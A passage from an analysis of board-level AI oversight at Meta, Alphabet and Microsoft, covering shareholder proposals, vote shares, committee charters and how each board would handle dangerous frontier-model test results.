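Five of the six AI proposals asked for a report or an outside assessment. The chatbot proposal went slightly further, since it would have given the board a specific piece of work to oversee. None of the six would have moved responsibility for AI from one group of directors to another, and none dealt with the severe risks of frontier models.

A 2024 proposal that did not mention AI might have changed the board's oversight of AI more than the proposals that did. The pension fund of the United Church of Canada wanted the lead independent director to be able to put items on the board's agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement. The two set the agenda together, so the proponents feared that Zuckerberg could keep a subject off it. The board replied that the lead independent director could already call a special meeting, and that the independent directors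 meet without management at every regular one. The directors could use these powers to discuss a dangerous model, but they would first need to know about the danger.

### Whether existing oversight makes a report unnecessary

The board has given the same basic reply to AI proposals each year: Meta already manages the risk, directors already oversee the managers, and a report would add nothing. It has not argued that the AI reports would cost too much, although it made that argument in 2024 against a study of raising the minimum age for social media. Its case therefore depends on whether shareholders can already get the information the proponents wanted.

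Shareholders can learn some of this information from Meta's publications, which cover where its training data comes from and how often it removes several kinds of harmful content. Large investors can also ask questions in private meetings, which someone with four shares is unlikely to get. As part of its 2025 shareholder outreach, Meta met with more than 50 shareholders, who together owned about 40% of its stock, and AI was among the main topics. Some of them may have voted against the proposals because they were satisfied with what they heard.

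The published material gives much weaker evidence on whether the precautions work. NLPC asked how Meta measures their effectiveness, and the board gave no measure in its 2026 response. Proponents of the misinformation proposal made a similar objection in 2024, pointing out that Meta's regular enforcement reports did not assess its handling of misinformation. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, had recommended publishing such data every quarter, but Meta had not done so, citing the work involved.

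Meta can also drop precautions that the board has cited. In April 2024 the board gave Meta's fact-checking network as one reason that a report on misinformation was unnecessary. Nine months later, Meta announced it was ending third-party fact-checking in the United States. A yearly report would at least have required Meta to explain what replaced fact-checking and how well the replacement worked.

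The board's responses include almost no details about the directors' own work that an outsider could check. In 2026 the board wrote that the Audit & Privacy Committee "regularly meets with management on our AI initiatives", but it gave no example of a risk the committee had examined or a decision it had changed. Some secrecy is reasonable, because directors need to speak freely and published minutes would help people who want to sue. But a board could disclose which subjects it reviewed and how often without revealing what anyone said.

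The proponents' requests did not fully match their complaint either. Managers could write a thorough report on training data without mentioning the directors. Only the 2022 and 2023 proposals would have had someone from outside Meta examine how a board committee did its job.

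## How Alphabet's and Microsoft's boards oversee AI

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft compete with Meta in AI. Alphabet's full board oversees AI and its committees handle parts of it, while Microsoft's board has assigned responsible AI to a committee on environmental, social and public policy matters.

### Alphabet's full board and its committees

Until October 2025, Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw most of the company's risks. Its remit, as quoted in a shareholder proposal in the database of ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, included finance, data privacy, competition, civil and human rights, sustainability and reputation. The quoted list did not include AI, but the committee also dealt with it. Alphabet (2024) told shareholders that regular reports from the committee and senior managers kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing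 AI strategy.

The proponents of the 2023 proposal doubted the committee's ability to oversee several of Alphabet's activities, including data privacy, content management and AI. The proposal won 8.4% of the vote. In 2025 the board split the committee's work between two committees, adopting the charter of Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* on October 22. The new committee oversees the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and legal compliance. Its charter requires it to meet at least four times a year but to review risks only "periodically".

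On the same day, the board revised Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*. The renamed Audit Committee kept responsibility for overseeing the company's accounts and infrastructure risks, including whether it has enough capacity, which is a major issue as Alphabet builds data centers for AI. Neither charter mentions AI or human rights, although human rights had been part of the old committee's remit since 2020.

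The two committees have the same three members. Roger Ferguson, an investment executive, chairs both. The others are Marty Chávez, a partner at the investment firm Sixth Street, and Robin Washington, Salesforce's president and chief operating and financial officer, who also chairs Alphabet's compensation committee. The new committee gives risk its own charter and meetings but no additional directors. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025, and the new committee met once in the ten weeks after its creation.

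In the same document, the board wrote that it oversees AI strategy and risk as a whole, and that AI comes up "regularly and extensively" at its meetings. It met eight times in 2025. The Risk and Compliance Committee helps with AI risks "as needed", and the compensation committee oversees AI talent.

This division is hard to interpret because, under its charter, the Risk and Compliance Committee is not responsible for any risk that the board or another committee oversees directly. The board says it oversees AI directly, so the charter could be read as excluding AI from the committee's responsibilities, even though the board also says the committee helps oversee AI. Directors can easily settle this, since any of them may attend any committee's meetings, but an outsider cannot tell whether the committee must review a new model's safety tests or may choose to.

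The committee probably gets much of its information about responsible AI from the organization run by Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer. Walker oversees legal, risk and compliance matters, as well as the teams responsible for content policy and responsible AI development. The committee regularly meets privately with senior managers, including Walker and the chief compliance officer when appropriate. Its charter also lets managers with authority over risk and compliance contact it directly at any time, so they don't have to go through the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

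### Two attempts to write AI into Alphabet's charter

In 2024, shareholders unsuccessfully proposed that Alphabet's board amend the purpose section of the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter so that it clearly covered AI. The committee would also have had to ensure that management fully carried out the company's AI Principles, a set of commitments first published in 2018. In the text published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), the proponents complained that they could not tell how the board resolved conflicts between those principles and its financial goals. They acknowledged that the charter already covered privacy and human rights, but thought AI was important enough to need its own mention.

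The pension plan of the United Church of Canada, which had asked Meta for a stronger lead independent director in 2024, led a new shareholder proposal at Alphabet in 2026. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE) filed it on the plan's behalf, asking for formal oversight of responsible AI and of AI risks to human rights, and for the Audit Committee to discuss significant AI matters with the full board.

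The proponents argued that removing human rights from the charters had left a gap just as Alphabet was spending more than $75 billion a year on AI and other capital projects. They named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had assigned AI to at least one committee. These four examples show that boards can do this, but not that it is common or that it prevents harm. In a press release, SHARE also pointed to a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, and to settlements of lawsuits alleging that AI chatbots had harmed minors. These cases are evidence of the risk, but they don't show that a different charter would have led directors to act sooner.

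Alphabet replied that the whole board was already responsible for AI, including its effects on human rights, and that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change. It also cited its directors' technical expertise. The point about flexibility is reasonable, because a detailed list of AI risks would soon be out of date, but the proponents had not asked for one. Their text would also have kept the full board involved.

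The proposal's choice of committee was a weaker point. It would have given AI to the Audit Committee, although the board had just moved legal, policy and operational risks to the Risk and Compliance Committee. The same three directors sat on both committees, so the choice would mostly have affected which committee's agenda included AI.

The 2026 proposal won 3.73% of the vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold 52.7% of the votes. If every share voted and both founders opposed the proposal, about 8% of the other votes were in favor. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some outside shareholders never vote. Even so, the proposal did much worse than any AI proposal at Meta in 2025 and 2026.

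### Misinformation and training data at Alphabet

Proposals requesting information won more support. A 2024 proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation won 45.7% of the independent vote, according to its backers. In 2026 Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, asked for an outside assessment of what else Alphabet could do about false information. It cited a finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, that Google's Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. It also listed lawsuits in the United States and Brazil over falsehoods that Google's AI had allegedly produced.

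Alphabet gave a more detailed answer than Meta's board usually has. Its testers had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke bad behavior from its models, it had developed an invisible watermark for AI-generated content, and it worked with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. These are real precautions, and readers can check some of them. But the board gave no figure for how often Gemini was wrong, the subject of the proponents' main statistic.

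NLPC, the conservative nonprofit that twice asked Meta for a report on AI training data, made the same request of Alphabet. Alphabet's board replied that the company tracks the origin of the data behind all its AI systems and lets website publishers opt out of having their pages used for training.

| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Share of all votes | Lowest likely independent vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 7.9% |
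| Assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Report on AI data use | 12.2% | 25.8% |
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 65.8% |

The last column assumes that every share voted and that Page and Brin opposed every proposal. Outside investors were about three times as likely to support a report on AI data as a change to the charter. They may have accepted the board's argument that it already oversaw AI, or thought that a charter's wording makes little difference. By contrast, most outside votes went to the proposal that would have ended the founders' control, as also happened at Meta.

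The charter proposal received so few votes that Alphabet can exclude a similar one for the next three years under the SEC's current rule on resubmitted proposals.

### Microsoft's committee for responsible AI

Of the three companies, Microsoft has the clearest written assignment of AI oversight, which goes to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Under its charter, as quoted by Microsoft, the committee helps the board oversee policies, programs and risks concerning "privacy, digital safety, and responsible artificial intelligence". The same sentence covers environmental sustainability and legal compliance in competition, trade and national security.

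"Responsible AI" is a broad term, and Microsoft's principles for it are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. A dangerous model would plausibly raise a question of reliability and safety, so the committee could take it up within its remit. The reference to national security is a weaker basis for doing so, because it concerns compliance with the law, and a model that could help design a weapon might not break any law.

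At Microsoft, the managers who run this work sit below the board. In 2017 the company set up the Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts who helped write its AI principles. Aether is not a board committee. Microsoft later added an Office of Responsible AI to coordinate the work across its businesses. The executives who lead its public commitments report to Brad Smith, the company's president and vice chair, who reports to Satya Nadella. Nadella is both chief executive and chairman, as Zuckerberg is at Meta.

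Microsoft also has an audit committee for its accounts, as Nasdaq requires. Some events would concern both this committee and the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. For example, if a faulty AI product led to expensive lawsuits, the audit committee would have reason to examine the cost, and the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee would have reason to examine the product.

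The audit committee is also changing. Committee member Carlos Rodriguez left the board in December 2025, according to Microsoft. The committee's chair, Disney finance chief Hugh Johnston, will leave in December 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, one of the board's best-known technology investors, is leaving the board at the same time.

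### AI votes at Microsoft

No founder controls Microsoft's votes, so its results are easier to interpret. A proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation won about 21% of the vote there in December 2023. Alphabet's misinformation proposal won only 9.3% of the total vote in 2026, but probably at least roughly 21% of the independent vote.

Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp* lists six outside proposals that shareholders considered at Microsoft's meeting on December 5, 2025. Three were directly about AI: oversight of the data it uses, ethics in choosing training data, and the sale of AI tools for oil and gas production. Two others dealt with human rights. One, on data centers in countries with poor human rights records, received more than 27% of the vote. The other, on whether Microsoft's checks prevent customers from misusing its technology, received more than 26%. Both percentages come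 from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing in support of a new vote on customer misuse.

That vote is due at Microsoft's next annual meeting, which the company's *Annual Meeting* page lists for December 8, 2026. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, leads the proposal, whose backers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million the year before. They want a report on how well the company detects misuse of its AI and cloud services, including misuse by armed forces.

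Their main example is the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which is campaigning against Microsoft on this issue, the company's first review did not find the misuse, and a second confirmed it only after journalists had reported it. The group also says employees had been raising such risks since 2024.

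If the account is right, making a board committee responsible for the social effects of Microsoft's technology was not enough to ensure that the company's own review found the problem before journalists did. The filing doesn't establish whether the committee asked about military customers and received wrong answers or never asked. The committee could only have acted on the information it received, which is also the main difficulty at Meta.

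Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reported that Microsoft agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, even as the SEC moves to end federal oversight of such votes.

### The three arrangements side by side

| | Meta | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body responsible for AI | Audit & Privacy Committee for products; full board for frontier models | Full board, with help from the Risk and Compliance Committee | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee |
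| AI named in a committee charter | Yes, generative AI | No | Yes, responsible AI |
| Severe risks of frontier models named | No | No | Not in the committee's stated remit on AI |
| Reporting to the full board | Committees report what they have done | Committees report when necessary or when asked | The committee helps the board with oversight |
| Who chairs the board | Zuckerberg, the chief executive | John Hennessy, an independent director | Nadella, the chief executive |
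| Founders' share of votes | 60.8% | 52.7% | No control |

If tests showed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a Microsoft director who wanted to discuss the results could point to the committee's responsibility for responsible AI. An Alphabet director could raise them with the full board as a matter of product strategy, or with the Risk and Compliance Committee as an operational or reputational risk. At Meta, the full board is the most likely place to discuss them, because the Audit & Privacy Committee's responsibilities are tied to compliance. None of these assignments specifically requires managers to report the results.

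### An audit committee, another committee or the full board

The argument for having an audit committee oversee AI is that its members are independent, it meets often, and it oversees internal auditors who can check whether managers are doing what they claim. Alphabet's Audit Committee has the same broad powers to investigate and hire advisers that Meta's former committee had. Directors who are used to questioning accounts may also be good at noticing when a safety report leaves something out.

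Financial training doesn't teach people to judge whether a safety test was well designed, and financial reporting has deadlines that AI oversight usually lacks. Meta and Alphabet responded to this problem in opposite ways. In June 2025 Meta gave one committee oversight of the accounts, privacy and generative AI, while in October Alphabet moved much of its risk oversight out of its audit committee.

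A different committee can give AI more time, and the board can choose members who understand it. Microsoft's arrangement also keeps AI with privacy and digital safety, which often raise the same questions. But its committee also handles the environment, antitrust and trade, so it is hardly a specialist body. A public policy committee may also be more comfortable discussing principles than asking whether to delay a profitable product. Alphabet's new committee shows that formally separating the work adds little expertise if the same people do it.

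Alphabet's best argument for having the full board oversee AI is that AI now affects almost everything the company does. Releasing a powerful model requires weighing revenue and competition against public safety, which a committee that sees only the risks can't do. The full board also has knowledge that its risk committee lacks. Hennessy is a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold is a professor of chemical engineering, bioengineering and biochemistry at Caltech. Arnold would be an obvious person to ask about a model's ability to assist with biological weapons, but she serves on neither the Audit Committee nor the Risk and Compliance Committee.

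The drawback is that when ten people share responsibility for a subject, it may not get close attention from any of them. Page, Brin and Pichai are also on the board, so directors may have to question the AI program in front of the company's founders and chief executive. It helps that the independent directors meet without them at every regular board meeting, but they still need someone to prepare the questions.

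Combining these approaches would make sense for frontier models. A small group of independent directors could examine the test results and bring the important ones to the full board for a decision. The 2026 proposal at Alphabet came close to this, although it chose a committee already busy with the accounts. A reporting duty would matter more than the choice of committee. Alphabet's risk committee receives reports from management "as necessary or appropriate", which leaves managers considerable room to decide what it learns. A charter could instead require managers to report any test in which a model reached a specified level of danger, and to do so before the company released the model.
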